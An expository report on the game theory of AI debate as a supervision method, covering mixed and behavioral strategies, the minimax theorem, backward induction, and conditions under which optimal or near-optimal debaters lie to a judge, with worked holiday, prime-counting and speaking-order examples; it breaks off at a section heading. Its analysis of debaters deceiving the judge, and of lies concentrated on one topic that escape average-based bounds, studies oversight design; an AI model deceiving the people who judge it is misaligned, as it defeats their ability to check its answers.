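# Mixed-strategy equilibria in AI debate and what randomized honesty would mean

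## The debate game and what a strategy is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human overseers cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems each give an answer and argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and the one the judge picks earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the best way to win is to tell the truth. If so, training two systems to win would also train them to be honest.

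Game theory is the natural tool for examining this hope because it studies how best to win against an opponent who is also trying to win. But the general theorem that such games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, holds only if players may choose at random. An optimal debater might therefore sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie, in proportions determined by the game.

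### The game of 2018

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. Each agent tries to maximize its own probability of winning, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum.

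The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Once trained, the system can stop after the second step and simply answer.

Irving and colleagues use the running example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each of these four statements is a move. The debate ends when one debater resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because a judge who had forgotten about passports might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first move. If Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she should have lost, because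 Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

The central claim about this game is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A refuter needs to find only one flaw, while a liar has to defend the whole story. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and expect it to be true in some settings and not others. Where it holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria (the equilibria just described) both agents "try to tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible", and that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can come close to such an equilibrium. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), was more cautious and offered no guarantee that debate would arrive at optimal play or at correct statements.

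The rules don't require either debater to lie. Both may defend the same answer, unlike lawyers or school debaters, who have to argue the side they are given. If debaters lie at equilibrium, they do so only because of the incentives.

A footnote gives two reasons why the hope refers to Nash equilibria rather than "optimal play". The paper also considers "versions where turns are simultaneous", and limited capacity "can make a perfect information game act as an imperfect information game". Two chess players see the same board, but neither can see the other's thoughts or, with limited computing power, work out everything the other might do. The effect is similar to hiding a hand of cards. As a partial remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest giving each agent access to the other's internal activations from earlier steps. Simultaneous turns and hidden information are the standard conditions under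 which best play can require chance.

Later papers keep this hope as a design requirement but differ in what they require. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires both debaters to be honest in the game's global equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly. This standard covers only the answers, so a debater could meet it and still mislead the judge in the argument that follows.

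### Plans, chance and information

A strategy is more than a move. Suppose that Alice has already answered Alaska, that Bali is in fact the better trip, and that both debaters know the expedited passport would arrive in time. A cut-down version of the remaining debate fits in a small tree, with Bob's payoffs on the right (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie when both give the same answer):

```
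Bob --- "Alaska" ------------------------------------------  0
 |
 +----- "Bali" --- Alice --- concedes ---------------------  +1
                     |
                     +------ "passport" --- Bob --- replies  +1


|


+----- drops it -1
```

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that fixes one move for every situation a player can face. Bob may have to move twice, so he has four: (Alaska, reply), (Alaska, drop), (Bali, reply) and (Bali, drop). The first two lead to the same play, since Bob never hears the passport objection after agreeing on Alaska. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Game Theoretic Analysis*, still count such plans separately, because a plan has to cover even the situations that its own first move rules out. For real debaters, the plans are enormous. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats each debater's strategies as whole programs. One debater's payoff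 is the probability that the judge's procedure accepts, and the other's is the probability that it does not.

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once before play begins. The pure strategies with positive probability form its *support*. A *behavioral strategy* randomizes separately at each decision. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, give a numerical example that can be adapted to Bob. Suppose he says Alaska with probability 0.5 and, when challenged, replies with probability 0.3. This behavioral strategy earns him 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2 on average against an Alice who always raises the passport. If he instead draws the pure strategy (Alaska, reply) with probability 0.6 and (Bali, drop) with probability 0.4, one draw determines both choices, and no pair of independent random choices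 gives the same distribution over pure strategies. A behavioral strategy could still produce everything an onlooker would see, and Kuhn's theorem gives the general condition for this. A language model that samples its words is close to playing a behavioral strategy, because it assigns a probability to each continuation given the transcript so far and draws one.

A player's choice can depend only on what the player knows. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. In the tree above, Alice hears Bob's answer before she responds. If she had to commit to a response without hearing it, the points after "Alaska" and "Bali" would form one information set, and she would have to make the same choice at both. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) defines a game as having *perfect information* when every information set contains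 a single point. Every player who moves then knows everything that has happened, and no moves are simultaneous. *Perfect recall* is a weaker condition that requires only that players never forget what they once knew or did. Poker players with good memories have perfect recall but not perfect information, because they cannot see their opponents' cards.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use these distinctions to divide a debate into two phases. In the *answering phase*, the debaters commit to their answers simultaneously, so neither knows the other's choice. In the *argumentation phase*, they alternate, and each sees every earlier argument. In their model, the debaters also know the true state of the world. The argumentation phase is therefore a game of perfect information, but the answering phase is not, so randomizing needs a separate justification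 in each.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the *value of the game*, and an *optimal strategy* is one that secures this value against every opponent. Bob's only optimal strategy in the small tree is (Bali, reply), and the value to him is +1. Alice loses whatever she does, so it is optimal for her to concede, to object that the passport won't arrive, which she knows is false, or to toss a coin between the two. Even a game of perfect information can therefore have equilibria in which a debater randomly chooses whether to lie.

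### Why a player might need a coin

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which chance does some work. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them together. Even wins if the pennies match, Odd if they differ. Even's payoffs are:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1 | +1 |

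No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player has lost and would have won by turning the penny over. Let Even show heads with probability *p*. His expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 if Odd shows heads and 1 − 2*p* if Odd shows tails. The smaller of these is the most he can guarantee himself for a given *p*. It is −1 if he always shows the same side, and its maximum is 0, at *p* = ½. The same reasoning applies to Odd, so the value of the game is 0 and each player's only optimal strategy is to show heads with probability ½.

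Tossing a coin protects Even against an opponent who might foresee his choice. It doesn't raise his expected payoff against an Odd who is also tossing one, since heads and tails then do equally well. The protection lasts only while Even's penny is hidden. If Odd could look at it before turning his own, Odd would win every time, however Even randomized. Order and secrecy therefore matter as much as the payoffs. In debate, the same question, judged by the same person, could call for randomization under one set of rules and not under another.

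### What a debater can randomize

A debater can randomize over *which answer to give*. If the question has one correct answer and the debater knows it, mixing between two answers means sometimes giving one it knows is false. The trained system may later answer users without a debate. If it opened with a false answer in one debate out of ten and kept that habit, one user in ten would get a false answer, with no opponent there to object. If a user instead asked for a restaurant and two were equally good, mixing between them would harm nobody.

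A debater can also randomize over *which true point to make*. Kovařík and Carey study this choice in isolation in a model they call feature debate, where the world is a list of features and each argument reveals the true value of one of them. The model excludes lies about features because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. True points can still support a false answer. Suppose the answer to a question is yes only if five particular features are all present, which they are, and each debater gets three turns. The judge initially thinks each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The debater arguing for yes reveals three of the five, and the debater arguing for no reveals three irrelevant features, perhaps chosen at random. Two relevant features remain unseen, so the judge puts the probability of yes at ¼, and the false answer wins. The random choice did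 not cause this result, since no irrelevant feature would have changed the judge's estimate. The pixel-revealing experiment in the 2018 paper is similar because the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them.

The remaining choice is *which opposing claim to challenge*. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with counting primes, a task too long for the judge to check directly. In a small version, Alice claims that there are eight primes below 16, five of them below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The true figures are six, four and two. Both of her sub-claims are false, so Bob can toss a coin to decide which to challenge. If he challenges the upper range, Alice has to divide her three primes between 8–11 and 12–15. Each of those ranges contains exactly one prime, so at least one of her new figures is also false. Bob follows the error to 12–15, then to 14–15, then to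 the number 15, which the judge can test. Choosing at random doesn't require Bob to lie, since either challenge would have been sound. If Alice had told the truth from the start, any accusation by Bob would have been false, but a rule that let him select a range for inspection without accusing anyone would avoid even that falsehood.

Only randomization over answers, then, need involve lying, and evidence that good debaters randomize is not yet evidence that they lie.

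Whether an optimal debater ever lies depends on how strongly one reads the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the game treats both sides alike, so its value is zero. On a strong reading, some honest plan never loses on average and beats every plan containing a lie by at least some margin *c*. A debater who lies with probability *p* then loses at least *p* × *c* on average against that plan. An optimal strategy never loses on average, so no optimal debater lies. The claim could also be true in a weaker sense, with most lies failing against most opponents. Some lies, like Alice's false objection about the passport, might then not lower a debater's average payoff, and an optimal debater may or may not tell them. It is also possible that no mixture of honest plans secures the value of the game, in which case every optimal strategy lies with some probability. Knowing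 the optimal strategies doesn't settle what a trained system will do, since self-play might reach any one of them or none.

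## What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value and an optimal strategy for each player, provided the players may randomize. A debate is finite if its rules limit the number of turns and the length of each statement, because each debater then has only finitely many complete plans to choose from.

### The minimax theorem

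List Alice's pure strategies as rows of a table and Bob's as columns, and let aᵢⱼ be Alice's expected payoff when she follows plan *i* and he follows plan *j*. If Alice draws her plan from a probability distribution *x* and Bob draws his from *y*, her expected payoff is K(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ. Von Neumann's theorem is that some number *v* satisfies

```
max   min  K(x, y)   =   min   max  K(x, y)   =   v
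 x     y                  y     x
```

The left side is the most Alice can guarantee herself if Bob knows her probabilities and picks the reply that hurts her most. The right side is the least Bob can hold her to if she knows his probabilities and picks her best reply. Alice can't guarantee herself more than Bob can hold her to. The two numbers are in fact equal, which Etessami (2026) describes as the surprising part in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing the probabilities in advance, as long as the draw stays secret.

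Without randomization, the most one player can guarantee winning may be less than the lowest limit the other can put on that amount. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives the example of a player who picks one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3, while an opponent tries to guess it. After each wrong guess the picker says whether it was too high or too low, and the guesser pays one unit per guess. A picker who always chooses the same card can count on only 1 unit, since the guesser might start with that card. A guesser with a fixed plan can limit the payment to 2 by starting with card 2. If the picker instead chooses cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, she collects at least 9/5 on average whatever the guesser does. This is the value of the game, because the guesser can also keep the average payment to 9/5 if he guesses card 2 first with probability 3/5 and otherwise tosses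 a coin to start with card 1 or card 3, guessing the other of those two next if he is wrong.

Against this guesser, each card earns the picker exactly 9/5. In general, every move in the support of an optimal strategy earns exactly the value *v* against an optimal opponent. The value is a weighted average of what these moves earn, and an optimal opponent prevents any of them from earning more than *v*, so none can earn less without pulling the average below *v*. Each of these moves is therefore a best reply to an optimal opponent, but it may be a poor strategy when played alone. A picker who always chose the same card would soon earn only 1 unit from a guesser who noticed.

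Suppose a debater's only optimal strategy is to give the true answer 60 percent of the time and a false one 40 percent of the time. Against an optimal opponent, her true and false answers would win equally often, so she could always give the true answer and win just as often. But if the opponent adapted to this change, she would win less often than her optimal strategy guarantees. Equal win rates for true and false answers therefore don't show that she could always be honest without doing worse.

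The theorem's only input is the table of payoffs, which in a debate records how the judge reacts. Any connection between winning and honesty therefore has to come from the judge and the rules. If the judge always preferred the longer answer, the game would still have a value and optimal strategies, but those strategies would be to give long answers.

### Debaters who take turns

Every finite game of perfect information, including the simplest form of debate, has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, called a pure-strategy equilibrium. *Backward induction* finds one by starting at the last decisions in the game tree, picking the best move at each, replacing each decision with the resulting payoff, and working back to the first move.

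Textbooks often call this result Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that Zermelo didn't use backward induction and considered only games without chance moves. The earliest proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Harold Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with the method, in 1953.

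The small holiday debate illustrates the method. At the end of the tree, Bob can reply to the passport objection and win (+1) or drop the point and lose (−1), so he replies. One step earlier, Alice loses whether she concedes or objects. At the start, Bob gets +1 for Bali and 0 for Alaska, so he says Bali.

To handle chance moves, backward induction only has to average the payoffs wherever chance decides. Suppose the judge is erratic and Bob's reply persuades him only 80 percent of the time. The reply is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to Bob. Alice gets −1 if she concedes and −0.6 if she objects, so she now strictly prefers to object that the passport won't arrive, which she knows is false. Bob still opens with Bali. Backward induction removes the need for either debater to randomize, but Alice still has an incentive to lie and does so every time.

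Irving and colleagues anticipated this kind of incentive. When only winning or losing counts, a player who is behind gains by making the outcome more uncertain, as Go players do when they start a large fight. A debater who is behind might search for a subtle argument or might lie. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores from the judge could discourage moves that make the outcome more uncertain but lower the player's average score.

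A pure equilibrium also need not be the only equilibrium. The textbook theorem that Schwalbe and Walker quote guarantees a unique equilibrium only if no player gets the same payoff at two endings. Debates that end in just a win or a loss almost always violate this condition. Moves often tie in these debates, and when two moves tie for best, a debater may choose between them at random.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, backward induction covers the argumentation phase. It covers the whole debate if the debaters also answer one after the other, as Alice and Bob do. It still applies if the judge interrupts with questions, since one can treat such a judge as a chance player whose moves follow fixed probabilities. Backward induction doesn't cover answers that the debaters choose at the same time, or debates in which one side knows something the other doesn't.

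Backward induction also assumes that a player can use any plan, including one with a response to everything, but real debaters have limited capacity. Suppose Alice can tell the truth, which leads to a tie, or tell one of three lies. Bob hears her before he replies, but he has room to learn a rebuttal to only one of the lies, and she doesn't know which. If she picks a lie at random, she wins two times in three, for an average of 1/3, compared with 0 for the truth. Bob can do no better than choose at random which rebuttal to learn. Alice's only optimal strategy is therefore to lie at random, even though the debaters speak in turn. If Bob had room for two rebuttals, the same random lie would average −1/3, and telling the truth would be optimal. The minimax theorem applies in both cases because it holds for any finite list of plans, however incomplete.

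### What alternating debate can decide

The main theorem of the 2018 paper covers debates in which the debaters take turns and have unlimited computing power. The judge, H, is a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and it outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alone, the judge can settle only the questions that such an algorithm can answer. If Alice may submit evidence, the judge can settle every question whose "yes" answers have a proof that is quick to check, a class called NP. Letting Bob respond enlarges the class again, and so does each further turn. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

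The proof relies on a known fact about PSPACE. For every problem in the class there is a suitable judge H such that the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

```
there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ ... such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) = 1
```

If Alice makes the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones, the formula means that Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob might say. Backward induction checks the same condition. The idea of powerful provers arguing before a limited judge is older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines.

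The judge here is deterministic and the debaters take turns, so one of them can force a win with a pure strategy. The verdict is correct if both play optimally. For a debater who can't win, however, every strategy is optimal, including those full of lies, as it is for Alice in the holiday debate. Irving and colleagues describe optimal play in the prime-counting debate as Alice stating the true count at the start, after which Bob has no winning response. He may then concede or accuse her falsely, and neither choice is a mistake in the theorem's sense.

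Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit each problem, so it doesn't show that a particular human judge would react in the required way. It does show that pure strategies are enough in this idealized form of alternating debate, so the debate's power doesn't come from chance.

### Turning a plan drawn in advance into choices made along the way

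The minimax theorem is about mixed strategies, but a language model that samples its words comes closer to playing a behavioral one. Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent under perfect recall. Every mixed strategy then has a behavioral strategy that gives the same probability to every course of play, whatever the opponent does, and vice versa.

The conversion takes only division. Suppose Bob draws (Alaska, reply) with probability 0.5, (Bali, reply) with probability 0.2 and (Bali, drop) with probability 0.3. He says Bali with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Given that he said Bali, the probability that his plan includes a reply to Alice's challenge is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The equivalent behavioral strategy is to say Bali half the time and, when challenged, to reply with probability 0.4. The total probability of plans that include a reply, 0.7, would be the wrong figure because most of it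 comes from a plan in which Bob says Alaska and never hears the challenge.

If Alice always challenges, the mixed strategy earns Bob 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.1. The behavioral strategy earns him the same, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1.

The division works because Bob still remembers saying Bali when Alice challenges him. A debater without that memory might have no equivalent behavioral strategy. With perfect recall, the minimax theorem also applies to debaters who randomize statement by statement. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, points out that Kuhn's theorem matters for the existence of equilibria in games played over several moves.

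### When an optimal debater lies

These theorems make it possible to sort debates by the role lying plays in them. In this report, a pure strategy is dishonest if it includes a lie, and a mixed strategy is honest if it gives zero probability to every dishonest pure strategy.

Lying is *unnecessary* for a debater if some honest strategy secures the value *v*, and necessary otherwise.

Lying is *permitted* if some strategy that gives positive probability to a lie also secures *v*. When lying is both unnecessary and permitted, the debater has a range of optimal strategies, because any mixture of strategies that each guarantee at least *v* against every opponent also guarantees at least *v*. She could lie at any rate from zero up to the rate in her dishonest optimal strategy. Optimal strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that any optimal strategy for Alice forms an equilibrium with any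 optimal strategy for Bob. An honest Bob therefore can't ensure that Alice is honest just by playing optimally.

Lying is *excluded* if the opponent has an optimal strategy that holds every dishonest plan to at most *v* − *D*, for some gap *D* greater than 0. This is a looser form of the margin *c* in the strong reading of the 2018 claim. No optimal strategy can contain a lie under this condition, for the same reason as in that reading.

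The holiday debate can be any of these cases, depending on how the judge scores it. The table gives Alice's payoffs after Bob has said Bali and intends to answer her objection.

| How the judge scores | Alice concedes | Alice objects falsely | Lying is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss counts the same | −1 | −1 | unnecessary but permitted |
| Bob's reply persuades only 80% of the time | −1 | −0.6 | necessary |
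| Conceding costs less than a refuted falsehood | −0.8 | −1 | excluded, with *D* = 0.2 |

Only the judge differs between the rows. Irving and colleagues suggest something close to the last row, with judges instructed to punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Such an instruction can give honesty a higher payoff than dishonesty where the two would otherwise tie.

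In a finite game, lying is always either permitted or excluded. The proof uses what Raghavan calls the equalizer theorem. If a plan earns *v* against every optimal strategy of the opponent, then some optimal strategy uses that plan with positive probability. Suppose lying is not permitted. Then each dishonest plan earns less than *v* against at least one of Bob's optimal strategies. If Bob mixes those strategies in equal shares, the mixture is still optimal, and every dishonest plan earns less than *v* against it. Because there are finitely many plans, the smallest shortfall is positive and can serve as *D*.

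That number may be tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 dishonest plans, and each loses 0.2 against one of Bob's optimal strategies and nothing against the other 999. Against an equal mixture of these 1,000 strategies, each plan loses only 0.0002 on average. An exactly optimal debater would still never lie, but a slightly suboptimal one could lie constantly.

### Play near equilibrium

Irving and colleagues raise this worry too. No practical system will reach optimal play, so what matters is how debaters behave close to it. They hope such debaters would be "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", but admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

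The gap makes it possible to say when the hope is justified. Suppose Alice's strategy is nearly optimal and secures *v* − *e*, where *e* is a small shortfall. Let *p* be the probability that she draws a dishonest plan. Against the Bob who punishes lying, her dishonest plans earn at most *v* − *D*. Her honest plans earn at most *v*, because this Bob is also optimal. Her average is therefore at most

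```
p(v − D) + (1 − p)v  =  v − pD
```

Since she secures at least *v* − *e*, *pD* ≤ *e*, and so *p* ≤ *e*/*D*. With *e* = 0.02 and *D* = 0.2, she lies in at most 10 percent of debates. The last row of the table reaches this limit, because an Alice who objects falsely in one debate out of ten loses exactly 0.02 on average. To lower the limit to 1 percent, training would have to reduce the shortfall to 0.002, or the judge would have to punish refuted lies more heavily.

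By Kuhn's theorem, the limit also applies to a debater who randomizes at every statement, and it covers the debate as a whole. A debater who lies independently in 5 percent of her statements tells at least one lie in about 40 percent of ten-statement debates. To stay within the 10 percent limit, she could lie in only about 1 percent of her statements.

When lying is permitted, there is no positive *D*, so the bound sets no limit and even a debater with no shortfall might lie every time. When *D* is smaller than *e*, the bound exceeds 100 percent and again sets no limit. The bound therefore answers the worry about near-optimal play only when lying is excluded by a gap that is large compared with the remaining error in training.

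Bob can sometimes create the gap by tossing a coin. Suppose Alice is counting the primes below 16 and plans to be truthful unless Bob inspects the range 12–13, in which case she will claim that 12 is the prime. If Bob always inspects the lower half when he sees no error, he never reaches this lie, so the plan doesn't lower her score. If he picks halves at random, he reaches it with probability 1/8, and she loses. Her expected score is then 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 instead of 1, a gap of 0.25. For the primes below 2²⁰, the gap for a lie about a range this small is only about four millionths, so the bound on planned lies is worthless. The lies Alice actually tells are easier to control. Bob can follow each one to a number that the judge can test, so telling a lie lowers her score by 2 points, the difference between winning and losing. If her expected score against this Bob is within 0.02 of the game's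 value, she lies in at most 1 percent of debates.

The protocol of Li and colleagues has a guarantee of this kind for the problems it covers. Alice can always win by honestly defending a true opening claim. If the claim is false, Bob wins with overwhelming probability by following one prescribed strategy, whatever Alice does. Alice therefore gives up nearly 2 points if she defends a false claim when she could have defended a true one, so *D* is close to its maximum.

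*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a weaker guarantee against false claims. It is based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies to it. For each dishonest strategy Alice might commit to, Bob has a reply that wins on average, but the reply can depend on her strategy. The *e*/*D* bound needs a single optimal opponent who punishes all dishonest plans, and having a reply to each plan doesn't guarantee that such an opponent exists.

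The shortfall *e* is also hard to measure because it is defined against the strongest possible opponent, while in self-play a debater faces only the current version of itself. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to a debater that has gone back to lying. During the honest part of the cycle, win rates would look ideal and a debater's measured payoff could equal *v*, even if its real shortfall, against an opponent that could still exploit it, was large.

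A small average shortfall can also hide frequent lying on one topic. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on training to reach an approximate equilibrium between *policies*, each of which determines how a system behaves in all debates, so the shortfall is an average over every question in training. If *D* is 0.2 on each question and the average shortfall is 0.002, the system lies in at most 1 percent of debates. But if those lies all concerned a single topic that makes up 1 percent of the questions, the system could lie every time on that topic.

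## Choosing answers at the same time

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters take turns arguing and see every earlier move, so they never need to randomize their arguments. But they choose their answers simultaneously, like the players in matching pennies, so an opponent might be able to exploit a predictable answer. Whether this is possible depends on how many answers there are and when the debaters learn who will speak last.

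### Turning the argument into a payoff

For any pair of answers, good debaters can use backward induction to work out the value of the argument that would follow. Kovařík and Carey treat that value as the payoff for the pair. This reduces a debate of any length to a table with a row for each answer Alice could give and a column for each of Bob's. The reduction works because both debaters know the true state of the world. If Alice knew something that Bob didn't, her answer might reveal it, and the value of the argument would depend on what he inferred.

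Suppose the rules treat the debaters alike, and a coin toss decides who argues first after both have answered. Swapping the two answers then simply swaps the payoffs, and debaters who give the same answer each expect 0. Game theorists call such a table symmetric. With one true and one false answer, it contains a single unknown, the margin *m* by which the truth beats the lie:

| | Bob: true | Bob: false |
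|---|---|---|
| **Alice: true** | 0 | *m* |
| **Alice: false** | −*m* | 0 |

Whatever Bob says, the true answer earns Alice more than the false one if *m* is positive, and less if *m* is negative. If *m* is zero, she can toss a coin but doesn't need to. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper prove in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2011) that every symmetric zero-sum game with two moves has a pure-strategy equilibrium. Matching pennies has two moves but isn't symmetric, because Even wants the pennies to match and Odd wants them to differ.

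With two possible answers, neither debater has to randomize, but nothing in the table favors the truth. The margin *m* depends on the judge and on what the debaters can argue in the time allowed. If the truth wins 60 percent of debates against the lie, *m* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and both debaters always tell the truth. If it wins 40 percent, *m* is −0.2 and both always lie, and neither gains by telling the judge that their shared answer is wrong.

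### When one debater knows it will speak last

The symmetry disappears if the debaters know the speaking order before they answer. In an example made up for illustration, Alice will speak last. She gains 0.6 on average when she defends the truth against a lie, and 0.2 when she defends a lie against the truth. Her payoffs are:

| | Bob: true | Bob: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: true** | 0 | 0.6 |
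| **Alice: false** | 0.2 | 0 |

Alice wants the answers to differ and Bob wants them to agree. If both told the truth, Alice would switch to the lie. Bob would then switch to the lie too, Alice would return to the truth, and Bob would do the same. One of them always has a reason to switch, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

If Alice tells the truth with probability *p*, she gets 0.2(1 − *p*) when Bob is truthful and 0.6*p* when he lies. The smaller of these is the payoff she can guarantee, and it is largest when the two are equal, at *p* = 0.25, which guarantees her 0.15. If Bob tells the truth with probability *q*, Alice gets 0.6(1 − *q*) by telling the truth and 0.2*q* by lying. These are equal at *q* = 0.75, where she gets 0.15 either way. The value of the game to Alice is therefore 0.15, and both debaters must sometimes lie to play optimally.

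Alice lies three times in four, even though her payoff for defending the truth is three times her payoff for defending a lie. She gets the larger payoff only when Bob lies, and he seldom lies because he would risk losing that much. If a payoff of 0.6 means that Alice wins 80 percent of the debates in which she defends the truth against a lie, and 0.2 means that she wins 60 percent of those in which she defends a lie against the truth, the winning answer is true in only about 46 percent of all debates.

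Now suppose the judge stays the same, but the designer draws the speaking order after the debaters have answered. A truthful debater facing a liar gains 0.6 when it speaks last and loses 0.2 when it speaks first, and each happens half the time. The margin *m* is (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so truth is the better answer for both debaters and the winning answer is always true.

Treating the debaters equally would not by itself produce this result. A designer could hold two debates with the roles swapped and add up the scores, which Duersch and colleagues describe as von Neumann's way of making any zero-sum game symmetric. But each debater could then give one answer in the debate where it speaks last and another where it speaks first. The combined game has a pure equilibrium only if the original game has one, which it doesn't here. A late draw works because each debater must choose a single answer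 for both positions.

A late draw can also make the debaters less honest. Suppose the two numbers are swapped, so that the last speaker gains 0.2 by defending the truth and 0.6 by defending the lie. With a known order, Alice would tell the truth 75 percent of the time and Bob 25 percent, and the winning answer would be true in about 54 percent of debates. With a late draw, *m* is −0.2 and both debaters always lie.

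### How much the speaking order matters

When the speaking order is known, the debaters have to mix only if position matters more than truth, meaning that one speaker has the advantage both when defending the truth against a lie and when defending the lie against the truth.

In the 2018 pixel experiment, two debaters revealed parts of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. Irving and colleagues note that the second player has an advantage because it can ignore the first player's move and use any winning strategy the first player had. In the four-pixel version, when the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 86.7 percent of games speaking second and 83.8 percent speaking first. When the liar didn't have to commit, those rates fell to 68.4 percent and 51.0 percent, so a liar who spoke last won almost half the games. Making the liar commit helped the honest debater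 more than speaking second did.

Human judges may favor whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey anticipated this, since an opening statement can anchor the judge's view. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked people to judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In the debates without deliberate manipulation, 75 percent of judges were right when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 32 percent when it spoke second.

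Taken at face value, these rates give the first speaker a payoff of 0.5 for telling the truth against a lie and 0.36 for lying against the truth. If the debaters knew the order in advance, the first speaker would optimally tell the truth about 42 percent of the time and the second speaker about 58 percent. If the order were drawn only after they chose their answers, truth would be ahead by a margin of only 0.07. But the experiment used four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The two accuracy figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and some or all of the gap between them may reflect how hard each mystery was.

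Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, also found an advantage for the first speaker, in a setting with no judge. Two weaker language models and a stronger one discussed each question for four rounds and settled it by majority vote. When the stronger model spoke after the weaker ones, it had less influence and the group was less accurate. Early speakers gained influence by getting the other models to change their answers, whereas a debater in a zero-sum game has no reason to give up a winning answer because its opponent objects.

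### Answering in turn and arguing at once

A designer could instead have the debaters answer one after the other, a variant that Kovařík and Carey mention. In the earlier example, Alice speaks last and gains 0.6 from defending the truth and 0.2 from defending a lie. If she also answers last, Bob tells the truth, because he then loses only 0.2 instead of the 0.6 he would lose by lying. Alice then lies every time. If she answers first, Bob does best to repeat whatever she says. She gets 0 whether or not she lies, so there can be an equilibrium in which she lies and Bob repeats the lie.

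*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) extends sequential answering to any number of debaters. They all know which of two answers is true, and each hears the earlier answers before choosing its own. If they disagree, they present evidence to a human who ignores that they selected it. Each piece of evidence adds 1 point to an answer's score, plus a small bonus λ if the answer is true. The bonus is negative when the true answer is harder to argue for than the false one. The debaters care mainly about winning and very slightly about whether the human ends up right.

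No debater randomizes in this game. With an even number of debaters, a tie is possible and λ breaks it, so they all tell the truth if λ is positive and all lie if it is negative. With an odd number, the larger side always wins and λ has no effect, so the debaters all follow their slight preference about the human. Adding a third debater can therefore turn a unanimous true answer into a unanimous false one.

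Designers can also have the debaters argue at the same time, so that nobody has the last word, but this adds guessing to the argumentation phase. Suppose Alice's answer is true and Bob has two false objections, either of which would persuade the judge if unanswered. Each debater has one statement left. If Bob speaks first, Alice rebuts his objection and wins. If Alice speaks first, Bob raises the objection she didn't rebut and wins. If they write their statements at the same time, they are playing matching pennies, so each should pick one of the two objections at random, and Alice wins half the time. Drawing the speaking order at random also gives her an even chance, without requiring either debater to randomize.

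### Three answers in a cycle

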